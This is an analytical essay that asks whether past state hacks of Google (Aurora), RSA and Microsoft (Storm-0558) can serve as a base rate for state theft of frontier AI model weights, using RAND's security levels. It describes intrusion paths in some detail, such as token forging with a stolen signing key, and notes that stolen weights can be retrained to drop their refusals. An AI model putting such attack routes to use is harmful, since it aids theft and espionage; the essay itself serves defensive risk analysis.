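# State intrusions into leading technology companies as a base rate for breaches of frontier AI developers

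## What the argument claims and what it needs

Governments have hacked some of the richest and best-defended technology companies in the world. In the operation known as Aurora, intruders reached Google's source code. Years later, the group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret number that a service uses to mark its login tokens as genuine. Writers on AI security cite such cases when they discuss frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They reason that if Google and Microsoft could not keep a foreign government out, an AI developer probably cannot either.

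Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. States have broken into technology companies that spend heavily on security.
2. Frontier AI developers hold assets that states want at least as much as what they took from those companies.
3. The developers' security is about as good as those companies' security, or weaker.
4. So anyone who estimates the chance that a state will breach a frontier AI developer should start from a high number, and move away from it only on evidence about that developer.

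### Who has argued this way

Advocates usually state the argument more loosely. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organization RAND, presents its first step. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for the report. They write that even organizations that invested heavily in security "have suffered severe breaches", and they list US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear program, US nuclear power plants, Google and Microsoft. The Microsoft example doesn't fit an argument about states well, because the footnote refers to Lapsus$, a hacking group with no known government behind it.

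Nevo discussed similar points in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. His main example was the SolarWinds hack, which he attributes to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers hid a back door in a software update that 18,000 organizations downloaded, then picked more than 200 of them, including Microsoft, for closer attention. Nevo concluded that securing a system against attackers of this kind "is really, really hard". He also warned against fatalism, since every improvement in security makes an attack more expensive, so fewer organizations can afford one.

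Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that "Microsoft, for example, is regularly hacked by state actors", as part of an argument that AI companies will need government help. He also cites an unnamed security expert's estimate that China could probably steal a future model if it made the theft its top priority, even after a private crash program to stop it. He reprints a remark by the investor Marc Andreessen, who says he assumes that China has already penetrated every American AI lab. The passage contains no evidence for that assumption.

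These statements all date from 2024 and don't show how well any developer guards its models today. They also corroborate one another less than independent sources would, since Nevo led the RAND study and Aschenbrenner recommends it to his readers as the best public resource. Each statement fairly infers from famous cases that defense is hard, but that inference doesn't provide a number to use as a starting probability.

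### Reference class, base rate and prior

Suppose a newcomer to a town wants to know how likely a bicycle left at the station is to be stolen. The station's racks always hold 400 bicycles, and thieves took 40 over two years. That is 40 thefts in 800 bicycle-years, or a rate of 5 percent per bicycle per year. The bicycles at the station are the *reference class*, the set of comparable cases from which the frequency comes. The 5 percent is the *base rate*. It also serves as the newcomer's *prior*, the probability assigned before considering anything specific to this bicycle. If the newcomer then buys a lock that cuts the risk of theft to a third, the estimate drops to about 1.7 percent.

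For companies, the corresponding unit is the company-year, which is one company observed for one year. The bicycle example also shows what the argument needs to work.

A list of breached technology companies shows that state intrusions happen, but not how often. To estimate a base rate, the argument also needs to count comparable companies with no known state intrusion, and the years in which none came to light at the breached companies. Choosing Google and Microsoft as the reference class because they suffered famous intrusions would determine the result in advance.

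The argument needs to allow for thefts that nobody reported. RAND warns that public cases are only a subset of real ones, especially for advanced operations. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed knew of attacks by highly resourced states, the vast majority of which were unknown to the public. A rate based on the public record is therefore probably too low, though outsiders have no good way of knowing by how much.

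The argument also needs a time period. A yearly breach rate of 5 percent compounds to a chance of about 40 percent over ten years, so calling the risk "high" means little without a stated period.

Steps 2 and 3 rest on an unsupported comparison between AI developers and the companies in the record. The usual evidence that states would want what AI developers have is the cost of training a model, which is a poor measure of its value to a spy agency. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A government may break into Microsoft to read its customers' mail, and an AI developer has less of that to steal. Aschenbrenner conceded in *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4 without the underlying recipe would not do much for the Chinese government, and he doubted that Beijing had yet grasped how much was at stake. He expected both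 to change within a few years, so on his account step 2 was weak when he wrote but would get stronger.

Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the software and hardware under machine learning are "shockingly insecure" by the standards of other software. He blamed the rush to market, and pointed to chip firmware that nobody audits and training tools that pull in large collections of outside code. Aschenbrenner rated the labs' security as not much above "random startup security". Neither measured anything, and the comparison is less clear-cut than they suggest, because Google DeepMind is part of Google, one of the past victims, and can rely on its security.

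### Model weights, and why nobody can recall a stolen copy

A large language model computes its answers using its weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on enormous amounts of text. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage and are the product of the computing power, the data and the engineers' improvements to the training method. Someone who copies them avoids those expenses but still needs hardware, some skill in machine learning and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights may partly reveal. In 2024 RAND estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

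A company can cancel a stolen password or signing key, which makes the thief's copy useless. A developer cannot cancel stolen model weights, because the file works on any suitable machine, including ones the developer cannot reach, and the thief can make further copies. The developer also cannot monitor the thief for abuse as it does its customers, because the thief's requests do not pass through its servers. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little further training removes the refusals, as Nevo pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris.

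Writing about models that anyone may download, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration similarly says that running a model locally makes its use harder to monitor. It adds that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, which affects how well legal takedown requests work. Such requests would help somewhat against a criminal gang renting servers, but very little against a government with its own data centers.

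Nevo said that whether the next generation of models would soon make a stolen one worthless depends on the thief's purpose. In economic or strategic competition, a stolen model loses value over time, although the theft might still save a country years of work. If a model can help someone do something terrible, it can still do so after the developer has released a better one.

Two capable models have leaked, Meta's Llama in 2023 and Mistral's Miqu in 2024, and RAND mentions them as one known case "and arguably two". They show that a leak is irreversible, but they are nearly worthless as precedents for state theft, and Nevo said much the same to Rodriguez and Harris. Neither leak involved a break-in. Meta was giving Llama to nearly anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway. Mistral had shared Miqu freely with its clients, and an employee of one of them uploaded it.

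### Five attackers and five security levels

Since no system is safe from everyone, RAND grades security by the attackers it can stop. It defines five categories of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). The table combines RAND's categories with Nevo's rough estimates of the resources for a single operation, from the interview with Rodriguez and Harris.

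| Level | Attacker the level should stop | People and money behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | Often one skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Dozens of people and up to $1 million, or an employee who already has access |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million |
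| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Perhaps thousands of people and $1 billion |

RAND says a system at any of the lower four levels "can likely thwart" its attacker, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the operations in its class. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn that level into concrete requirements, keeps the word "plausibly". RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, which also requires storing the weights on a network with no outside connection. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that both companies are at or just below SL3.

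The experts whom RAND consulted mostly agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no defense would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Nevo thinks the known cases refute the idea that standard industry practice is enough. He also finds the opposite extreme somewhat overstated, because governments are known to have wanted some secrets that they never got.

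The distinction between OC4 and OC5 matters most for a base rate. According to Nevo, attacks described as state-sponsored are usually OC4. The most capable states can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 for a handful of goals. The public record of intrusions into technology companies therefore probably reflects mostly routine state effort. If a government made a developer's weights one of its few top priorities, the past rate would underestimate the risk to that developer.

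RAND also rated 38 methods of attack from 1 to 5 on how feasible they are for each category of attacker. Each rating is for a single operation against an average technology company with basic defenses. Turning the ratings into a yearly probability would require knowing how often states try, which states do not publish. A count of past intrusions avoids this problem, because the number of successes per year reflects both how often states try and what share of their attempts succeed.

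### Three events under one word

"Breach" can mean any of three events, and each needs its own estimate. An intruder may gain a *foothold*, the first account or machine they control inside a company. They may steal internal data such as emails, documents or customer records. Or they may steal a *core asset*, the thing the company most needs to protect, which may be source code, signing keys or, for an AI developer, model weights.

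RAND makes a similar distinction in its ratings, counting an attack as a success only if it brings the intruder closer to the weights. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions does not count.

Some secrets are hard to classify as either internal data or core assets. Aschenbrenner treats algorithmic secrets, the technical breakthroughs behind new models, as a second asset beside the weights, and in 2024 he thought protecting them was more urgent than protecting the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that they are harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a short conversation can give some of them away. An intruder who reads a research team's email may therefore obtain something as valuable as source code. The distinction is clearer for weights, because a thief has to move a very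 large file out of the company.

Advocates of the argument tend to conflate different kinds of events. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner discusses whether China could steal the weights of a future model and writes that states regularly hack Microsoft, but his example is stolen email. He also cites a Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of copying AI code. That case does concern a core asset, but the employee already had access and did not break in.

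An outside intruder needs a foothold before taking anything, so the chance of losing a core asset to an intrusion equals the chance of a foothold multiplied by the share of footholds that end in such a loss. As a hypothetical example, if the yearly chance of a foothold were 20 percent and one in twenty footholds led to the loss of a core asset, the yearly chance of that loss would be 1 percent. Using the 20 percent figure as the chance of stolen weights would overstate the risk by a factor of twenty. The share is also hard to estimate from public records, because a company has little reason to announce a foothold that it found and closed within a day, while the theft of source code or a signing key is much harder to keep quiet.

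## Operation Aurora and the theft of source code from Google

Operation Aurora is one of the few state-linked intrusions in which outsiders can trace the intruders' path from initial access to a core asset. In late 2009, hackers operating from China entered Google's corporate network and stole intellectual property. Google announced the theft about four weeks after discovering it, but did not specify what the hackers had stolen. Much of the commonly repeated account comes from one unnamed person who spoke to the New York Times. The security company McAfee named the operation after finding references in the malicious code suggesting that the attackers called it "Aurora".

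### From an instant message to the source code

*Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System* (Markoff, 2010) gave the fullest account of the break-in. Markoff's source, who had direct knowledge of Google's investigation, said the break-in began with an instant message to a Google employee in China, who clicked on a link and opened a website that the intruders had prepared.

Attackers in the operation first gained access by exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser. McAfee's *More Details on "Operation Aurora"* calls it a zero-day, meaning a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix for it. Opening a malicious web page on a vulnerable computer installed a program that let the intruders remotely view, create and change information on that computer.

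An up-to-date browser might have stopped the attack, even though the intruders used a zero-day. History of Information's *Exploit Code for Attacks on Google Released on the Internet* reproduces a CNET report in which Microsoft said that the targeted computers ran Internet Explorer 6, although versions 7 and 8 were already available. McAfee noted that a protection that version 8 turned on by default could block the only exploit known at the time. The intruders might still have found another way in.

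The intruders used the employee's computer to reach the machines of a group of software developers at Google's headquarters in California. They seemed to know the developers' names already, and may have found them in Moma, an internal directory of what each employee works on. They then gained control of the repository where the team stored its source code. Markoff's source said they copied the code of Gaia, the program that lets people sign in once for almost all of Google's services. The raid on Gaia took less than two days. According to the Deccan Herald's version of Markoff's article, the intruders sent the code to computers at Rackspace, a Texas hosting company that knew nothing about it. It is not known where the code went next.

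iTnews' *Google hackers wanted intel on Chinese spook monitoring* gives a different method of entry, booby-trapped PDF files. Both versions could be true of the wider operation, because investigators told Markoff that the intruders used different software at different companies. For Google itself the browser account has better support, since McAfee had examined the malicious code.

Google detected the intrusion in mid-December 2009. Markoff's figure of two days covers only the theft of Gaia, not the dwell time, which is the period between an intruder's entry and detection. At another prominent Silicon Valley company, investigators found signs of intrusions going back more than two years.

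Google disclosed the intrusion on January 12, 2010, in *A new approach to China*. David Drummond, the company's chief legal officer, wrote that the same attackers had targeted at least twenty other large companies and that Google would no longer censor its search results in China. In an update on March 22, Google announced that it was redirecting visitors from its Chinese search site to an uncensored one in Hong Kong.

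Drummond wrote that the attack originated in China, but he did not accuse the Chinese government of carrying it out. The public evidence was thin, as investigators had traced the attacks to computers at two campuses in China but conceded that they might have originated elsewhere. In September 2010 George Kurtz, McAfee's chief technology officer, said in GCN's *How Google attacks changed the security game* (2010) that he did not know whether anyone would ever establish definitively that it was China. The evidence that a state was responsible is stronger now. Google's threat analysts later linked the group behind Aurora to Storm-0558, which several sources tie to the Chinese government, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

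### What the intruders took or reached

Google itself reported the theft of unspecified intellectual property and of data from two Gmail accounts, limited to subject lines and account details such as the date of creation. Google believed that a primary goal of the attackers was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, and that they had failed to do so.

During its investigation, Google also found that outsiders were routinely reading the email of dozens of other campaigners for human rights in China. It thought the outsiders had most likely tricked these users into giving up their passwords or infected their computers with malware. These cases don't belong in a count of intrusions at Google because they didn't require breaking into Google.

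The report that Gaia was stolen comes from one of Markoff's sources, and Google declined to comment on it. Another person told Markoff that Google had not described the stolen software even in a classified briefing to the Senate Intelligence Committee. In 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board provided some indirect support for the report. Drawing on a briefing from Google, the Board said that the Aurora group searched companies for the source code for account logins, the engineers who worked on it, and the location of the cryptographic keys for login cookies (the files that keep a user signed in). A group with those interests would want Gaia, though the Board did not say that the group had taken it.

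The intruders apparently did not get users' passwords. Experts who spoke to Markoff worried that someone with access to the repository might have put a back door into Gaia, though they thought this would have been remarkably difficult once Google's security staff knew of the theft. They also worried that someone might study the stolen code for flaws that Google's engineers had missed. Google could not get the copy back, but it could make the copy less useful over time by continuing to change the program.

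In May 2013, current and former US officials said that the intruders had also reached a database with years of information about US surveillance targets (The Japan Times, 2013). It included court orders authorizing surveillance, some of which could have covered Chinese agents who used Gmail. The officials thought China wanted to find out which of its agents American investigators were watching, but it was unclear how much the intruders had learned. Fox Business' *China Hackers Targeted Spy Info in Google Attack* credits the story to the Washington Post, whose sources iTnews describes as unnamed officials. If the officials were right, the public did not learn about one of the most sensitive parts of the intrusion for more than three years.

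### Why the source code was easy to reach

In March 2010, Kurtz and a colleague from McAfee explained at a security conference how the Aurora intruders had gone after source code. Software companies keep their code in software configuration management systems, which store each version of a program and let many engineers work on it at once. According to CRN's *RSA: Aurora Hackers Targeted Google Source Code*, Kurtz said that many organizations guarded their financial systems tightly but left these repositories "broadly accessible". An intruder who got past the outer defenses could copy, alter, or add to the code.

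*Google Hackers Stole Source Code of Global Password System* (2010) quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, then McAfee's vice president for threat research, as saying of the repositories, "No one ever thought about securing them." According to CIO, Kurtz said that companies barely monitored these systems and that engineers around the world needed access to them, which gave an intruder several ways to reach the code.

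McAfee also published a list of flaws in a widely used product made by Perforce. Perforce (2010) objected that McAfee had tested a trial version, which ships with its security features turned off, and had not shown that the flaws played any part in the attacks. It said the intruders had posed as legitimate users. CIO and eWeek say that Google used Perforce, but McAfee's paper does not specify whether it did.

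Both companies had a commercial interest in the dispute, since McAfee sold security software and Perforce sold the product under criticism. But they agreed that once the intruders controlled an employee's computer, they could use that employee's access to the code and faced few other barriers. At companies like those attacked, a large share of such compromises could have led to the loss of a core asset.

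Kurtz drew a lesson from Aurora that resembles the argument about AI developers. He told GCN that if this could happen to Google, "a very sophisticated organization with very good security", it could happen to many companies. McAfee's own findings weaken that inference. Google may have had good security by the standards of 2009, but if its repositories were as open as those McAfee found elsewhere, it protected its source code poorly. A company that restricts and monitors access to its core assets would be harder to steal from in this way, even if its employees clicked on as many malicious links.

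### The other companies

No one has published a full list of the companies that the Aurora group attacked, and the totals vary. Google first reported at least twenty others. Markoff wrote of more than two dozen, and CNET's sources said there were more than thirty in Silicon Valley. CNCF's *Operation Aurora*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on software suppliers, counts more than 34 organizations. According to eWeek, Kurtz thought the hackers had got into at least thirty companies and perhaps as many as a hundred.

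Apart from Google, Adobe gave the clearest confirmation of an attack. In a statement quoted by Krebs on Security (2010), Adobe said it had learned on January 2, 2010 of "a sophisticated, coordinated attack" on its own network and those of other companies. It said it had no evidence at the time that the attackers had compromised sensitive information. The evidence for attacks on the other companies is weaker.

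| Company | Basis for naming it |
|---|---|
| Google | Its own announcement, including the theft of intellectual property |
| Adobe | Its own statement about an attack, with no known loss of sensitive data at that time |
| Yahoo, Symantec, Juniper Networks, Northrop Grumman, Dow Chemical | Unnamed sources in CNET's report |
| Intel | CRN's article, which cites no statement from Intel |
| Morgan Stanley | Later lists by CNCF and the Cyber Safety Review Board |
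| Rackspace | CNCF's list; in Markoff's account, intruders used its computers to receive the stolen code |

The totals of twenty to a hundred companies are unsuitable as the numerator of a base rate. Google's figure counts companies the attackers targeted, which may include some they failed to breach. It also includes finance, media and chemical companies, which don't belong in a count of technology companies. And unnamed victims can't be matched with the years in which they weren't breached.

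Operation Aurora offers some evidence of how often victims disclose intrusions. Of at least 21 targets, two made clear public statements, which is less than one in ten. According to Markoff, Google executives said privately that the vast majority of the other companies had not acknowledged the attack. Kurtz said that many of the companies did not know about it until Google told them. If Google had not gone public, most of these intrusions might never have been recorded, even as part of an anonymous total.

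### RSA and the route through a security supplier

In 2011, intruders broke into RSA, a security company whose SecurID product protected logins at other organizations. A SecurID token is a small device that shows a short code, which changes about once a minute. The device computes the code from the time and a secret number. The organization's login server holds the same secret, so it can check the code. An employee who logs in remotely types the current code along with a PIN or password. The code is meant to prove that the employee is holding the device.

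The intruders stole secret keys used to generate the codes for SecurID tokens, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, at a time when tens of millions of people used the tokens. Someone who has a token's secret key can compute its codes without the device, which removes the protection the customer bought the token for. To open an account, the thief still needs to know whose token it is and get the PIN or password.

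In June 2011, RSA confirmed that information from the theft had been used as part of an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin, the US defense contractor. Lockheed said it had detected the attack and that no customer, program or employee data had been compromised. RSA blamed a nation state for the original break-in, and the Board reports that Google's analysts linked that break-in to the group behind Aurora.

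RSA's secrets were valuable chiefly because its customers relied on them. A state may therefore attack a company of little interest in itself to reach that company's customers. In a base rate, the intrusion counts as a breach of RSA, because the intruders entered its systems. But it also endangered Lockheed Martin, whose own defenses had not failed at that point. A rate that counts only break-ins at a company's own network will miss some of the risk from its suppliers.

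### What Google changed

Google's first changes came quickly. Hours after the announcement it said that it would add a layer of encryption to Gmail, and it tightened the security of its data centers. The larger changes appear in the Cyber Safety Review Board's report, which relies on what Google told the Board. Google rebuilt much of its login system and its internal network, with four main changes:

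- **Zero-trust access.** A computer inside the office network no longer gets access simply because it is inside. The system checks the user and the device before granting access to a service. This makes it harder to move from one employee's machine to another team's repository, as the Aurora intruders did.
- **Hardware login keys.** Employees prove their identity with a small physical device that follows a standard called FIDO. The device responds only to the genuine website, so a password typed into a fake login page is not enough for a thief.
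- **Tokens with a record of issue.** When Google's system issues a login token, it gives the token a unique identifier and records it in a database. A thief with a stolen signing key could forge a token with a valid signature, but the database would contain no record of it.
- **Automatic key rotation.** Google replaces its signing keys automatically where it can, and it shortened the validity of tokens that it does not check against a database. A stolen key therefore becomes useless sooner.

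The last two changes are especially relevant to the Aurora group's interest in login code and keys, because they protect against someone who has studied how a login system works and stolen one of its keys. But hardware keys would not have stopped the first step of Aurora, because the intruders exploited a browser and did not need the employee's password.

The Board does not give dates for these measures. It says Google uses recorded tokens "as much as possible" and full automation "where possible", which leaves room for exceptions. The Board examined Google's practices for comparison and did not test whether an attacker could get around them.

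### Whether a breach makes a company safer

If companies learn from being breached, past intrusions will overstate the risk to those same companies today. Google is the best example. It changed the parts of its systems that the intruders had targeted, and no comparable break-in at Google by a foreign state has become public since. Advocates of the base-rate argument should accept the changes themselves as real evidence that Google learned, much stronger than a general promise to take security more seriously would have been.

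The absence of another publicly known state intrusion at Google since Aurora is only weak evidence that its security improved. Google was founded in 1998, so Aurora was the one publicly known state intrusion in roughly its first twelve years. If the yearly risk had stayed at one in twelve, the chance of getting through the sixteen years from 2010 to 2025 without another would have been (11/12)^16, or about 25 percent.

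Undisclosed intrusions weaken the evidence further. If every intrusion became public, a yearly risk of 17 percent would leave only about a 5 percent chance of a clean public record over sixteen years, so a risk that high would look unlikely. If only half became public, that chance would rise to about 24 percent. If one in ten did, roughly the share of confirmed Aurora targets whose intrusions became public, it would be about 76 percent, and we could learn almost nothing from the clean record.

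A 2011 McAfee report, quoted in beSpacific's *McAfee White Paper on Global Cyberattacks*, found that such intrusions "occur largely without public disclosures". Google is probably more likely than most companies to find an intrusion and announce it, as it did in 2010. The lack of an announcement from Google is therefore stronger evidence that no intrusion occurred than it would be from most companies, but Google can't announce an intrusion it hasn't detected.

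The record is also clean only under a narrow definition of a breach. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that US and British intelligence agencies were tapping the private links between Google's data centers. This gave them access to Google's data without its permission, by a different route from the one used in Aurora. A company can fix the weaknesses one intruder found and still have others, and better login tokens do little against an employee who already has access.

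A company can learn as much from breaches at other companies as from its own. The Board found that Amazon and Oracle had also built login systems that resist the theft or forgery of tokens, and neither is among the named victims of Aurora. It criticized Microsoft for not making comparable changes, even though Aurora and the RSA theft had shown what attackers were after. A company's history of breaches is therefore a poor guide to how well defended it is now. An AI developer can adopt Google's measures without first being breached, and whether it has done so would be better evidence about its risk than the time since its last known breach.

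## The Microsoft signing key stolen by Storm-0558

In May 2023, a Chinese group known as Storm-0558 began reading the email of Microsoft's customers. The group had one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to make login tokens that Microsoft's mail service accepted as genuine. Microsoft had not by then rebuilt its login system as Google had. The fullest account comes from a report completed in March 2024 by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts. The board questioned Microsoft, several victims and rival cloud companies.

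### How a signing key and a token work

When someone logs in to an email service, an identity system checks their password and any second factor, such as a code on a phone. It then sends their browser a token, a short piece of data that identifies the user and includes an expiration time. The browser sends this token to the mail server with each request, so the user doesn't have to keep typing the password.

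To let the mail server tell real tokens from forged ones, the identity system adds a digital signature to each token, a number it computes from the token's contents and a secret signing key. Each signing key has a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. The mail server looks up the public key in a published list and uses it to check the signature. If anyone has altered the token, the check fails.

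A stolen signing key is far more useful to a thief than a stolen token, which works for one user until it expires. With the key, the thief can create a new token for any user the key covers, without a password or a second factor. The Board calls signing keys the "cryptographic equivalent of crown jewels" for a cloud provider.

### How a consumer key from 2016 opened business mail

Microsoft runs two identity systems. One is more than twenty years old and serves consumer accounts, including Hotmail. The other, now called Entra ID, serves companies and governments. Each has its own signing keys, and a key from one system should not work in the other. The stolen key was a consumer key that Microsoft created in 2016.

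By 2023, regular rotation should have made the key useless. Microsoft had automated rotation for business accounts but still replaced consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. It stopped rotating consumer keys in 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. According to the Board, Microsoft had meant to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but delayed because it had difficulty strengthening the consumer key system. Microsoft also had no automatic alert for the responsible teams when an old key was still active.

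Even a valid consumer key should have given access only to consumer mail. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the flaw to September 2018, when the company began publishing the public keys of its consumer and business systems in one place, for applications that served both kinds of customer. A program that used the shared list had to check that the signature was valid and that the key came from the right system, but Microsoft's standard code library checked only the signature. When engineers moved the mail service to the shared list in 2022, they assumed the library did both checks and didn't add the missing one, so the business mail service would accept a token signed with a consumer key.

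If Storm-0558 took the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, the group probably couldn't have used it to open business mail at first. A change Microsoft made in 2022 would have removed that limit and made the key close to a master key. Microsoft doesn't know when the group noticed, and guesses that it found out by trial and error. The damage from a stolen secret can therefore grow after the theft, if the company changes its systems in a way that lets the secret open more.

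### What the group read

The Board counts 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts as compromised, with at least 391 of the accounts in the United States. The victims abroad included four government bodies and four educational institutions. The group got into the mailboxes of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Congressman Don Bacon and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Several of the victims at the State Department were preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing that June.

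The group could have taken far more than it did, because the key and the validation flaw together gave it access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organizations. Microsoft thinks the group held back to avoid detection. The security company Wiz argued that the key might also have opened other services, including SharePoint and Teams, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Steals Microsoft Signing Key, Spies on US Government*. Microsoft says its logs show that the group used the key only for mail. The number of victims therefore reflects what the group chose to read and is a poor measure of how well Microsoft's defenses contained the intrusion.

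The start date is uncertain too. Microsoft dated the first access to May 15, 2023, but it normally kept the relevant logs for only thirty days, and the Board heard that the group may have started earlier.

### How the State Department noticed

The State Department's security team found the intrusion with an alert it had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert used the MailItemsAccessed log, which records access to mailbox contents. Microsoft supplied this log only to customers who paid for a premium license. The team had three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access, and its rules compared each application's behavior with that application's normal behavior.

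On June 15, 2023, the team saw anomalies, and the next day the alert went off several times. Although the activity could have been innocent and the alert had given false alarms before, the team investigated and contacted Microsoft that same day.

Microsoft first assumed an ordinary cause, such as stolen passwords or infected devices. The company took ten days to work out that the intruders were signing their own tokens with a Microsoft key. Acting on Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices to look for stolen tokens, without success.

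Almost immediately after Microsoft invalidated the key, it saw the group turn to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. The Board dates the invalidation to June 24, two days before the date it gives for Microsoft's discovery of the forged tokens, so one of the two dates may be imprecise. Invalidating the key also helped the investigation. Microsoft's own systems no longer used it, so anything signed with it had to come from the intruders.

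Victims without the premium license could do much less. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on June 23 that the group had taken data on June 21, but logs later showed access from June 6. The department couldn't examine the earlier period itself, because Microsoft had not collected the detailed log for customers who hadn't bought it. Some individual victims mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam. Congressman Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he changed the password without using the link. The FBI later told him what had happened.

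Few if any of the other victims had the license, and the Board heard that few organizations studied this log in detail. If the State Department had not written its alert, the intrusion might have gone on much longer and might be missing from any count made today. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft later extended the logging to all its customers. But an outside customer could notice this theft only because the intruders used the key to read that customer's mail. If someone copied an AI developer's weights and ran them elsewhere, no customer's logs would show it.

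### The intrusion of 2021

Storm-0558 had been inside Microsoft's network before. In April 2020 Microsoft completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, which worked on 5G and advanced networking. Microsoft believes the group had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device, having targeted the engineer for their experience in that field. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login and let the device connect to its network without detecting the compromise. The intruders captured one of the engineer's login tokens and used it to impersonate them.

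This intrusion lasted from April to August 2021. The group opened various internal documents, and Microsoft concluded that the group was looking for material on identity systems and the management of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft also believes the group obtained sensitive authentication data.

Microsoft thinks this intrusion is probably connected to the theft of the key, but no direct evidence links them. According to the Board, Microsoft's main reason is that it knows of no other Storm-0558 intrusion into its network. This is weak evidence, because Microsoft needed a customer's help to notice the events of 2023 and could easily have missed another intrusion. The group's interest in identity systems is better evidence, though it shows only what the intruders were looking for.

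If Microsoft is right about the engineer's device, the group got its foothold partly by luck. It had broken into a small company to get that company's technology, and Microsoft then bought the company and took in the compromised machine. An AI developer that buys startups, or hires their staff and lets them bring their laptops, runs the same risk however well it guards its existing network.

### The search for an explanation

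Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key. One was that an insider took it when Microsoft created it, and another was that the group had a quantum computer able to break the encryption. For each hypothesis, a team tried to show how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would now detect it.

On September 6, 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how Storm-0558 could have obtained the key. A consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, known as a crash dump. Microsoft wrote that the snapshot contained the key because of a software fault. Staff then moved the snapshot to a debugging system on the corporate network, where the compromised engineer's account could reach it. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough, but called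 this "the most probable mechanism by which the actor acquired the key".

Soon after publication, Microsoft realized that the post was inaccurate, since it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board so in November 2023 but didn't correct the post until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still that the key had left the secure environment through operational errors and that the group had then reached it through an engineer's account. Lawfare's commentators judged that the crash-dump theory had fallen from "most probable" to "theoretically possible".

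Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material", and the Board disagreed. Customers who believed the September post would have thought that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw. The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, and it could not rule out that the group had taken other keys. Meanwhile, Microsoft's first explanation had spread. Infosecurity Magazine, for instance, reported the leak into the crash dump as fact, and people who tell the story today may be repeating an explanation that Microsoft has partly withdrawn.

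Nothing published since appears to establish how the key left the company. Microsoft's post still carries the March 2024 correction, with no later finding added. Microsoft now calls Storm-0558 Antique Typhoon.

The case provides limited evidence about dwell time because the date of the key's theft is uncertain. The State Department noticed that its email was being read about a month after the first known access. But if the group stole the key in 2021, the theft went undiscovered for roughly two years.

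### The same group as in Aurora and the RSA theft

The attribution to China is firmer than it was for Aurora in 2010. Microsoft describes Storm-0558 as a China-based espionage group and says with high confidence that it is a distinct group. The FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found the campaign consistent with a sophisticated state group. Many of the victims worked on US policy toward China, which also fits the attribution.

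The link to the earlier cases rests mainly on Google's analysts, who tied only "at least one entity" connected with Storm-0558 to the group behind those cases. That claim is narrower than saying the same people carried out all three intrusions, and the evidence for it is not public. The Board nevertheless treats the three as the work of one actor when it criticizes Microsoft for failing to learn from the first two.

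If the link holds, a single group stole Google's source code, the secrets behind RSA's login devices and a Microsoft signing key within fourteen years. The three cases would then be less independent than they look, because they would reflect one group's long interest in login systems, which are valuable because they give access to other people's accounts. The group might pursue model weights just as persistently, but its record doesn't show that it wants them.

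### Why the Board called the intrusion preventable

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It based this partly on what other cloud companies were already doing, and described the systems of Amazon and Oracle alongside Google's redesign.

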